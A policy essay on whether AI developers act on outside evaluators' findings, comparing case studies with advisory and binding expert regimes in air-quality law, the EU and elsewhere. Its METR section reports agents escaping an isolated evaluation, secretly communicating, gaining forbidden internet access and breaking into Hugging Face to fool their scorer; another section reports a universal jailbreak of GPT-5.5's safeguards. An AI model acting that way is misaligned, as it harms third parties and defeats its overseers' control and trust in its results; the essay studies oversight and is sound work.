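CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product launched in July 2025 that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer session in which the agent was working and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI described the findings in a September 2025 post and said it had fixed both problems within one business day of receiving the report.

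CAISI's advisory finding worked about as well as such findings can. CAISI told OpenAI exactly what was wrong, and OpenAI fixed it and credited CAISI with the discovery. The fix didn't require OpenAI to withdraw the product or give up anything it wanted to sell. However, the public account of the fix comes from OpenAI, which did not report a retest by CAISI.

OpenAI responded more fully to its advisers when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such models, so OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious person could make them by training them itself toward harmful skills in biology and cybersecurity. The company thought few outside organisations could repeat such a large experiment, so it asked outside experts to review the method and recommend improvements. OpenAI says the recommendations led it to change the final training process. It published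 which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.

OpenAI had in effect accepted a duty to respond. Readers could see what the experts had recommended and judge the company's reasons for declining. But the experts were advising on how to run an experiment, and running it better might add some weeks of work. A recommendation not to release the models would have tested OpenAI's willingness to listen much more.

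### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI judged it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to offer the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests from anyone it had not vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI tested those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work.

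OpenAI said it had addressed the problem. In campaigns it organised with outside testers, the final version of the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. However, UK AISI could not properly test whether that version worked, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

OpenAI's campaigns are evidence that it repaired the known weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks that nobody had yet found, and a universal jailbreak in six hours suggests that there may have been others. The natural check would have been to let the same testers try again. Suppose the old safeguards had allowed them to find a universal jailbreak every six hours on average. The chance of finding none in 18 hours would then have been only about 5% if the safeguards were no better than before. Three times the original effort without success would therefore have been fairly good evidence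 of an improvement. (A single jailbreak is a poor basis for estimating an average, so a careful tester would want more than 18 hours.)

The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in the Transformer article that a company should not be the one to decide whether such a model is safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. But whether UK AISI should have a veto is a separate question from whether it should be able to finish its test. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. UK AISI completed only the first round of tests on GPT-5.5.

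### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days on its premises. Their job was to establish the facts about harm that had already happened, rather than to forecast harm as in a pre-release evaluation.

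METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Its main finding was that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been stuck on tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they began to cooperate on ways to fool the software that scored their work. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

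OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), put more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions, though it also described their preoccupation with the scorer. The difference could affect the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already had them and were trying to make their success look legitimate.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the company's handling of the breach and its planned remedies. Those exclusions matter because, by OpenAI's account, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who responded to a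 related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A regulator would probably want an outsider to find out why they didn't know, but the only published explanation comes from OpenAI.

The evidence also had gaps. The agents' records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which METR said were often unreliable. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called these AI readers "very credulous" because the reasoning of the agents they were studying often swayed them. A small share of the agents' messages and activity was also missing from the data.

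OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR said that, apart from omissions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. Developers sometimes accept looser terms. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), four companies gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of what it published.

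After the breach, OpenAI adopted more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. It began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when METR's report came out.

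None of these measures can be traced to METR with any confidence. OpenAI attributed them to the incident itself and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It had started shutting down the evaluation on 19 July, ten days before METR's researchers arrived. The closest match between a finding and a measure concerns the impossible tasks, which METR identified as a cause of the cheating. OpenAI says it is now training its models to recognise a broken task and stop safely. But OpenAI had its own evidence for this, having found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

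METR wrote that its work had partly informed OpenAI's own report, so it may well have influenced the company's plans. Under the Belfer definition, though, a measure counts as a response only if OpenAI credited it to METR, however much METR had contributed. METR also has not verified that the measures will work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's proposals for future investigations include checking whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. METR accepted that a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

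### Cheap repairs and costly delays

| Finding and recipient | What acting on it required | What changed | Outside check of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo to Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4 often deceived | Keep that snapshot out of use | Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version | No repeat of Apollo's tests in the system card |
| CAISI to OpenAI: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Repair the software | OpenAI reported both fixed within one business day | No retest reported |
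| Outside reviewers to OpenAI: weaknesses in the gpt-oss tests | Improve an experiment | OpenAI adopted some recommendations and explained its refusals | Readers could compare the recommendations with the answers |
| UK AISI to OpenAI: a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | Strengthen the safeguards | OpenAI said it had addressed the problem | Campaigns organised by OpenAI, but no adequate test by UK AISI |
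| METR to OpenAI: how agents cooperated in the breach | Left to OpenAI | Many new controls, none credited to METR | Remedies outside METR's scope |

In these cases, developers acted most clearly on findings that identified a specific, easily repaired fault. This fits the earlier model of override costs, in which a board follows advice when following it is less burdensome than rejecting it. Repairing two software flaws takes little work, while ignoring them could embarrass the developer if an attacker also found them. Holding back a finished model could hurt a company far more than criticism for releasing it.

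The cases are too few to establish a pattern, and four of the five involve OpenAI. None shows how a company responds when an evaluator advises it to delay a finished model, since Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic had reason to replace anyway. OpenAI's pause in training shows that a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety. But it paused after its own agents had broken into another company, and an actual break-in is more persuasive than an evaluator's forecast of harm.

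The 25 documented responses in the Belfer Center study would be a larger sample, but sorting them by cost could mislead. A company can easily credit an evaluator for finding a particular software flaw, but its response to a finding that a model tends to deceive people may be spread across months of training that had several other purposes. Suppose companies act on half of 100 specific flaws and half of 100 broader faults, but publicly credit the evaluator for 40% of the specific repairs and only 4% of the broader ones. The study would then record 20 responses to specific flaws and 2 to broader faults, making companies look ten times as responsive to specific flaws even though they acted equally often on both. To find out whether the difference is real, an investigator would need the companies' internal records of what they changed, when and why.

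## Rules that make a decision-maker answer the panel

A duty to respond would create those records as companies make their decisions. It leaves the decision-maker free to reject a finding but makes doing so harder. On its own, the duty has almost no such effect, because a company can satisfy it with one polite sentence, so several other rules have to support it.

### How an advisory finding becomes costly to ignore

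A mandatory referral rule requires the company to send a model to the outside panel before its board can vote, whether or not the board wants an opinion. Without this rule, the board could avoid an awkward finding, such as that Model M completed a simulated network intrusion in 3 of 10 runs, by not asking the panel to review the model.

The panel then publishes its finding, without details that would help an attacker, so that customers, journalists and other researchers can compare it with the board's reply. A deadline stops the board from replying a year after the launch only if missing it has a consequence. The company will want a quick reply if it can't release Model M until the board has replied, but otherwise it has good reason to delay.

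The board's reasons must be specific enough to check. An outsider can't test a statement like "We considered the finding and judged the risk acceptable." Suppose the board instead writes that the panel's result was a fluke, because Model M succeeded only 4 times when the board's staff repeated the test 100 times. Anyone can calculate that a model with a true success rate of 4% would succeed three or more times in ten runs less than 1% of the time. A fluke is therefore unlikely, and the panel can ask how the staff's test differed from its own.

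Someone other than the board also has to judge the reply, and for a government agency this is usually a court. Even judges without expertise in hacking can notice that a reply fails to address the finding, and they can order the agency to reconsider.

### The duty to respond in US air quality law

American air quality law combines all of these rules, and it has a long record because Congress created its scientific committee in 1977. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air. The main limit for each pollutant must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance.

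The EPA must review each limit at least every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a body of independent scientists appointed by the head of the EPA, must conduct its own review on the same cycle. Its recommendations are due about a year before the agency's deadline, according to the 2026 ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw). The EPA does not have to follow them. But when it proposes a limit, it must summarise the committee's findings and recommendations and explain any important difference between them and its proposal. It must do so again when it adopts the final rule.

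States, companies and health groups regularly challenge the limits before the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The judges give the EPA a great deal of latitude on scientific questions, but they check that it considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. The table shows four of these decisions. (Fine particles, often called soot, are measured in micrograms per cubic metre of air, and ozone in parts per million.)

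| Limit | Committee's advice | EPA's choice | Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, annual average (2006) | 13 to 14 | 15 | Sent back, 2009 |
| Ozone, to protect health (2008) | 0.060 to 0.070 | 0.075 | Upheld, 2013 |
| Ozone, to protect plants and other public welfare (2008) | A separate limit on exposure over a season | Same as the health limit | Sent back, 2013 |
| Fine particles, annual average (2024) | 8 to 10 (majority), 10 to 11 (minority) | 9 | Upheld, 2026 |

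### Reasons that failed

In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15. The committee had asked for 13 to 14, partly because studies in Phoenix, in Santa Clara County in California and in eight Canadian cities had linked short-term exposure to ill health in places where the annual average was already below 15. The EPA replied that it did not dispute the committee's account of the studies, but thought it "more appropriate" to use them for a separate daily limit.

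In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA's explanation was inadequate. The agency had stated a preference without explaining why short-term studies had no bearing on the annual limit. It had also used such studies to set the annual limit in 1997 and could not adequately explain the change.

The EPA had argued that its daily limit of 35 would protect people from short-term exposure. But the committee had already pointed out that some cities have fairly dirty air all year yet rarely exceed 35 on any day, so the daily limit would require little of them. The EPA also predicted that measures to reduce pollution on the worst days would reduce it on ordinary days too, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. However, according to the study it cited, the improvement in those cities had probably come from controls on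 other pollutants. The judges could follow this without being epidemiologists, because the committee had made a specific objection and they could check whether the EPA had answered it.

The court refused to consider another letter that the committee sent the EPA shortly after the agency's head signed the rule, because it came too late to affect the decision. The court also refused to consider an argument that the EPA first made in its court brief. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from releasing a model and finding its reasons only after somebody sued.

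The court's remedy was weaker than its reasoning, because it told the EPA to reconsider the annual limit but left the limit in force. EM Magazine reported that the agency would probably respond through its next regular review, which was already well advanced. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, more than six years after the committee had asked for 13 to 14.

### Reasons that sufficed

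The ozone case had a different result, although the committee's advice was stronger. All 23 scientists on its ozone panel recommended lowering the limit from 0.08 to somewhere between 0.060 and 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075 in 2008. It was sued both by states and health groups that thought this was too lenient and by Mississippi and several industry groups that thought it was too strict.

The EPA had explained the evidence in detail. The agency and the committee were both sure that ozone did harm at 0.08. The best experiments at lower levels had exposed 30 healthy volunteers to 0.06, and at most six of them had lost 10% or more of their lung function. One of the committee's own advisers had called the amount of data "pitiful". Population studies also suggested that ozone did harm at low levels, but the EPA thought other pollutants might be responsible. It concluded that a limit below 0.075 was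 less likely to bring real benefits and more likely to require unnecessary cuts.

The D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) upheld the health limit, but the EPA came closer to losing than the result suggests. It had never explained why harm was uncertain at 0.070, the highest level the committee would accept. The judges wrote that this omission would have been "unacceptable" if the committee had concluded that people were likely to suffer at that level. But the committee had said only that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070, without specifying whether it expected harm at 0.070 or wanted a wider margin of safety. Whether to expect harm is a scientific judgment, but Congress had left the EPA to choose the margin of safety, which is partly a judgment of values.

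Under the ruling, an agency can depart from its advisers in two ways. It can dispute their science if it has a sound scientific reason backed by evidence, or it can accept their science and explain the policy considerations that led it to a different limit. This is close to the separation of facts from decisions that Kantrowitz wanted, except that the committee's findings are not final. They work more like a presumption, which the EPA can reject only with evidence of its own.

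A panel therefore has more influence under this kind of rule if it keeps its findings separate from its recommendations. Suppose the panel testing Model M wrote that the model's true success rate was very probably above one in ten, and gave its calculation. The board would have to dispute the calculation or acknowledge that it was releasing a model with that ability. If the panel wrote instead that overwhelming evidence supported a delay, the board could reply with general remarks about uncertainty.

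In October 2015, the EPA lowered the ozone limit from 0.075 to 0.070, as the committee had wanted (EPA, *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone*, 2015). Lisa Jackson, who took over the agency in 2009, had also thought 0.075 too lenient (Lazarus, 2013). The D.C. Circuit (2019) rejected the challenges to the new health limit. The committee's early advice may have helped, but the EPA had also carried out a new review by then, under a different president.

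### A change of government

In June 2026 the same court used the EPA's reasons for a 2024 decision to protect that decision from the agency's new leadership. In 2020, when the committee was divided, the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12. In a new review, the committee unanimously found that 12 was too high, and the agency lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. Two members served on the committee for both reviews, and one of them changed position because of newer evidence.

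Industry groups and Republican-led states sued. The EPA defended the new limit until Donald Trump returned to office, and then said it would write a replacement. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike the limit down. A court order would have spared the EPA from having to explain, as it would in a replacement rule, why it was departing from its committee's unanimous view.

The judges refused because they found that the EPA had adequately explained the 2024 limit at the time, by citing new studies, the committee's advice and a fresh look at older evidence. AP (2026) reported that the ruling left the limit in place "for now", since the EPA can still try to replace it, though it will have to answer the committee if it does. The members of release boards change too, and a written reply to a panel would make it harder for new directors to drop a safeguard without explaining what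 had changed.

### When the decision-maker is more cautious than its advisers

The European Union's courts have required similar reasons from an institution that was stricter than its scientists. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. One was virginiamycin, and Pfizer was the world's only producer, according to the case note *Precautionary Principle*. The Council feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drug and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that this use of virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern.

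Pfizer asked the EU Court of First Instance, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), to annul the ban. The court held that the committee's opinion was only advisory, but that an institution departing from such an opinion must give specific reasons whose scientific quality is at least comparable to the opinion's. The Council met this standard. According to UNEP's (2002) summary, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the claim that the Council had failed to state its reasons.

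The same principle would apply to a government that blocked an AI model after a panel had found little danger in it. If an independent panel had cleared Fable 5, Commerce could hardly have defended its unexplained order against the model under such a rule.

A rule that requires reasons comparable in quality to the panel's burdens some decision-makers more than others. A regulator with three machine-learning specialists may be unable to write a credible reply to a panel of sixty, so in practice it has to accept the panel's findings even when they are wrong. A frontier developer employs hundreds of researchers and can produce a long technical rebuttal of almost anything. The rule therefore needs a reviewer who can judge the quality of a rebuttal regardless of its length.

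### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the EU AI Office and national authorities, mainly about general-purpose AI models. Its strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. It may also issue one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model, which carries stricter obligations. The alert has to include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, so the standard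 is much lower than it would be for a binding finding.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. However, the regulation provides for paying experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members apparently aren't paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

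The panel may find it harder to get evidence than time. A member appointed by the Commission to lead one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 members, agree. The AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees and the developer hands over the documents, only the lead member and two contributors may see them. An alert needs a majority of the panel, which is 31 votes when all 60 places are filled. If an alert relied on such documents, at least 28 of those votes would have to come from members who had not read them.

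The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure online system. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, and it can ask for more information before the two weeks begin. If it decides to act, it must inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act then allow it to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself or with outside experts, and require the developer to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, they allow the Commission to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. Three panel members advise on any measures taken.

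If the AI Office decides not to act on an alert, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why, even though a majority of the panel considers the model a risk to the whole Union. The same regulation does require the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. Copying the phrase "stating the reasons" from the articles on those requests into the article on alerts would remove the inconsistency.

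The *Pfizer* ruling is unlikely to make the AI Office answer the panel. Pfizer could go to court because the Council had banned its product. If the AI Office closes an alert, the developer has no reason to sue, and EU law makes it difficult for members of the public to challenge a decision that doesn't single them out. In the United States, states and health groups could sue over a limit they thought too lenient, and they won in 2009.

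The public might not know that an alert existed. The regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must publish, including members' declarations of interest and the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where these would reveal trade secrets or other protected information. The list does not mention alerts. A lawyer might argue that an alert counts as an opinion, but an alert about an unreleased model would contain a lot of confidential material, which the secretariat would not have to publish.

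As of 5 November 2026, the European Commission's page about the panel mentioned no alert. It reported a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody has to publish an alert, so the lack of one on the page is only weak evidence that the panel has not issued any.

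### Audits in Illinois

A finding can also have legal consequences even when no one has to answer it. Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like earlier laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

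Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. An independent third party must check whether the company has complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. The law also covers the auditor's access and how the results are reported, kept and published, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

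The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the rules, not whether its model is safe. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute's phrase "independent audit of compliance", which fits this narrower purpose. Because the company writes its own framework, an auditor could find full compliance at a developer that had promised very little, while a developer with stricter promises has more ways to fail. An annual audit may also come many months after the release of the model that caused concern.

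An auditor can't veto a release. An adverse audit matters chiefly because it gives the state's attorney general evidence that the company has broken the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. If the attorney general doesn't act, a health charity or an injured user can't sue to enforce it, unlike the American health groups that could sue over soot. The company would still face bad publicity over any results that are public.

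Two other parts of the Act come closer to a duty to respond. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change with a justification within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. As Skadden describes this last duty, the developer must disclose the evaluators' involvement but need not respond to their findings, so it could comply by writing that UK AISI had tested its safeguards for two weeks.

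### Certificates as a defence in court

Legislators in California and Connecticut have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation, a state-approved private body that checks AI developers' safety practices and certifies those that meet its standards. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let a developer use its certificate in its defence if it was sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified model. Certification was to be voluntary, so a company could release a model without it.

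The value of such a certificate depends on how the rule is drafted. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the company was careless, so a presumption that a certified company took reasonable care would change little if the same evidence could rebut it. A complete defence would protect the company much more, because it could end the case even if the certifier had made a mistake.

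Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over Model M to cost it $200 million, and a certificate would reduce this to $50 million. The developer would be willing to spend up to $150 million on the tests and repairs needed to get one. This could produce more safety work than a critical report it is free to ignore. But the developer would gain just as much from a certificate from a lenient certifier that required hardly any repairs. It would also have no reason to seek a certificate for a model that was sure to fail, so certifiers might never examine the most dangerous models.

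### Boilerplate and delay

Critics of duties to respond can object that lawyers will learn to satisfy them with standard paragraphs. Once a company knows which phrases are acceptable, it can thank each panel, mention uncertainty and proceed as planned. The air quality cases give this objection some support. The EPA won the ozone case with fairly general statements about uncertainty at low ozone levels, and the judges admitted they could not tell exactly where the agency and its committee disagreed.

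But the judges blamed the committee for that, because it had not made the basis of its advice clear. They also repeated an established rule that an agency may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" to justify its actions. It must discuss the evidence and connect it to its choice. The EPA's vague answers on fine particles failed in 2009 because the committee had named particular studies and a specific weakness in the daily limit. A panel can thus make boilerplate much less useful by writing findings that a standard paragraph obviously does not address.

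This defence depends on a reviewer, which a company's release board normally lacks. One inexpensive substitute would be to let the panel publish a short comment identifying any finding that the board's reply had not answered. The comment would not be neutral, since the panel would be judging criticism of its own work, but readers would at least learn which points were still in dispute, as Mazur's experts did when they exchanged letters about power lines.

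Delay is the more serious objection for AI. The law required the EPA to complete its review of fine particles in five years. The EPA took nine, and finished only after environmental groups had sued over the missed deadline. A challenge to its 2020 decision then went unresolved for more than five years while two administrations asked the court to wait. A frontier developer may replace a model several times in that time. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a court working at this speed would have ruled years after they ended.

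Writing replies to the committee took very little of that time. Most of it went on reviewing a huge scientific literature, missed deadlines, waiting for judges and changes of government. An AI panel's findings would usually concern one model and a few dozen tests, and OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Two weeks seems a reasonable time for a board to answer a finding about Model M, provided the panel also has a deadline, so that it can't delay a release by spending months on its tests.

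Legislators would still have to decide what happens while a dispute continues. In the American cases the existing limit stayed in force, so people went on breathing air that the committee considered unsafe. If a company could release Model M as soon as it had filed any reply, people would likewise be exposed to a model that the panel considered unsafe, and a judge who later found the reply inadequate could do little about copies that users had already downloaded. But if every model were held until a court had ruled, a rival could stall a harmless product simply by suing. A compromise would be to give an independent reviewer a few days to check that the reply addressed each finding, and to leave any argument about whether the reply was right until after the release.

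## Findings that bind

If people can argue about the company's reply only after release, the company has in practice already won the argument. A binding finding settles the factual question before the board votes, though the board still decides what to do.

### The steps to a binding finding

The procedure begins with a written question, which sets the scope of the binding answer. For Model M, the question might be whether the release candidate, with its classifiers switched off, can complete the simulated network intrusion in more than one run in ten. The answer would bind the board on network intrusion by that version of the model, but not on biological weapons or on a version the company has since trained further.

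The panel and the company then submit their evidence, and each sees the other's. The record closes on a fixed date, after which neither can add anything. Suppose the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in the panel's tests and 4 of 100 in the company's. The company has to hand over its hundred runs before the record closes, instead of presenting them to the board just before the vote. The panel may then discover that the company's staff gave the model only half as much time per run as the panel did. The closed record also protects the company, because the panel can't rely on a test that the company had no chance to answer.

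The panel gives its answer, its confidence and its reasons. It may also answer that the evidence does not permit a finding, in which case the board may form its own view.

The company can challenge the finding only on limited grounds. It can argue that the panel answered a different question from the one it was asked, ignored evidence in the record or included someone with a stake in a competitor, but not that other experts would have weighed the same evidence differently. A reviewer who accepts the challenge sends the question back to the panel instead of answering it.

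Finally, the board has to begin from the finding. If the panel finds that Model M can complete the intrusion in more than one run in ten, the board must start its written decision with that ability and explain why the company will or will not release a model that has it.

### A power that WTO panels have left alone

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) provide for two kinds of expert body, one whose conclusions bind and one that only advises. When one government complains that another has broken a trade agreement, a small dispute panel, usually of trade lawyers and diplomats, hears the case. Some complaints concern prohibited subsidies, payments that a company gets only if it exports goods or uses domestic parts instead of imported ones.

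Under the WTO's agreement on subsidies, a dispute panel may ask the Permanent Group of Experts whether a measure is a prohibited subsidy. The WTO's subsidies committee elects the group's five independent members. The experts must review the evidence at once and give the accused government a chance to defend its measure. The panel sets their deadline and must accept their conclusion "without modification". If they conclude that the measure is a prohibited subsidy, the panel must recommend that the government withdraw it without delay.

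The WTO's dispute rules let a panel request a written report on scientific and technical facts from an expert review group. The report is only advisory. The group works under the panel's authority, and the panel decides what the group will examine, according to a University of Oslo guide to key terms.

WTO members have taken an active part in electing the permanent group since 1996, according to *Permanent Group of Experts under the SCM Agreement*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, but no dispute panel appears ever to have asked the group for a conclusion. No panel appears to have set up an expert review group either, so we lack what could have been a good test of whether binding force matters. In disputes over hormones in beef and over asbestos, the panels instead consulted scientists individually and weighed their answers themselves.

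The binding force of the permanent group's conclusions cannot fully explain why it has no work, because the advisory groups have none either. Panels may have found it quicker to question a few scientists than to organise a group. They also need less help with subsidies than with toxicology, because many panellists already know trade law. Still, a panel that referred a subsidy complaint to the permanent group would hand over most of the decision. Whether a measure is a prohibited subsidy is partly a legal judgment, and if the group finds that it is, the remedy follows automatically. Few decision-makers would choose to give up that much, and panels have complete discretion over whether to ask. A release board with the same discretion would probably leave a binding expert panel unused too.

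### Doctors who bind judges

Victoria, Australia, has a binding procedure for medical disputes between injured workers and insurers. A conciliator or a court can refer questions to a medical panel, such as whether the worker can return to light duties or whether the job contributed to the injury. If the dispute has reached court, either side can generally insist on a referral. The panels handle thousands of cases a year.

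The panel consists of doctors, who read the file and usually examine the worker. They normally have 60 days to answer, and must give their opinion in a certificate with written reasons. Any court dealing with the matter must accept the opinion as "final and conclusive". If the panel finds that a warehouse worker can lift ten kilograms, the judge can't prefer the opinion of the worker's own surgeon, who thinks he can lift nothing. The judge still decides whether the law entitles the worker to be paid.

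In *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that a medical panel's opinion was binding only in the dispute that had given rise to the questions referred to the panel. Kocak had injured his neck at work in 1996. He claimed compensation under the state's scheme and separately asked a court for permission to sue his employer for damages, which required him to show a serious injury. The panel gave an unfavourable opinion on questions referred in the compensation claim, and the employer wanted to rely on it in the other case. The High Court held that the judge deciding whether Kocak could sue did not have to adopt the panel's opinion.

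The High Court also held that a medical panel must set out its "actual path of reasoning" in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel made an error of law. Victoria's Court of Appeal had thought that the panel should also explain why it disagreed with other doctors who had examined Kocak. The High Court rejected that requirement because a panel's job is to form its own opinion, not to judge between rival ones.

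The first part of the ruling would suit AI well. If experts reviewing a release to a hundred vetted customers find that Model M is too weak to attack a company network, their finding should not bind a board deciding a year later whether to publish the model's weights. By then other people will have built better tools for the model, so the board will face a different question even if the model is unchanged.

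The standard for reasons seems too low for an AI panel. A low standard saves time, and a doctor's judgment of a sore neck may be hard to explain fully. But an AI panel will often contradict the company's own tests, and the difference usually has a cause that can be found, such as a shorter time limit or weaker software around the model. If the panel didn't have to explain why it preferred its own 3 in 10 to the company's 4 in 100, the board would be bound by a number that its own staff had good reason to distrust. Publishing the explanation would also help the next panel avoid the mistake, if there was one.

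### The panel that was to verify AGI

The best-known plan for a binding expert determination in AI was part of a commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, who announced new terms for their partnership on 28 October 2025. Several of Microsoft's rights would last only until OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide by itself when the company had built AGI. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that it had.

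OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's cloud service had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI. Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves ran to 2032 regardless of what the panel found.

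The panel would have guarded only against OpenAI declaring AGI too early, which the company stood to gain from doing. The experts could have refused to confirm such a declaration, but if OpenAI had built AGI without announcing it, they would have had nothing to verify. The clause also had no bearing on whether a model was safe or whether anyone could release it. The announcement left out most of what a binding finding needs to work, including who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, and how they would test a phrase like "most economically valuable work". Two panels could read that phrase differently and reach opposite answers about the same model, and billions of dollars would depend on which panel the companies had appointed.

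Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through other cloud companies. If the verification clause survives, very little now depends on it. The companies do not appear to have named any experts before they made the change. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want other cloud partners, so the new terms do not show that the companies rejected expert panels as such. But both companies were more comfortable relying on a fixed date than on a panel's reading of a vague definition.

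### Three proposals in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained the same day that the order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Three proposals would go further, but they differ in whether experts can establish facts that someone else must accept and whether anybody can stop a release.

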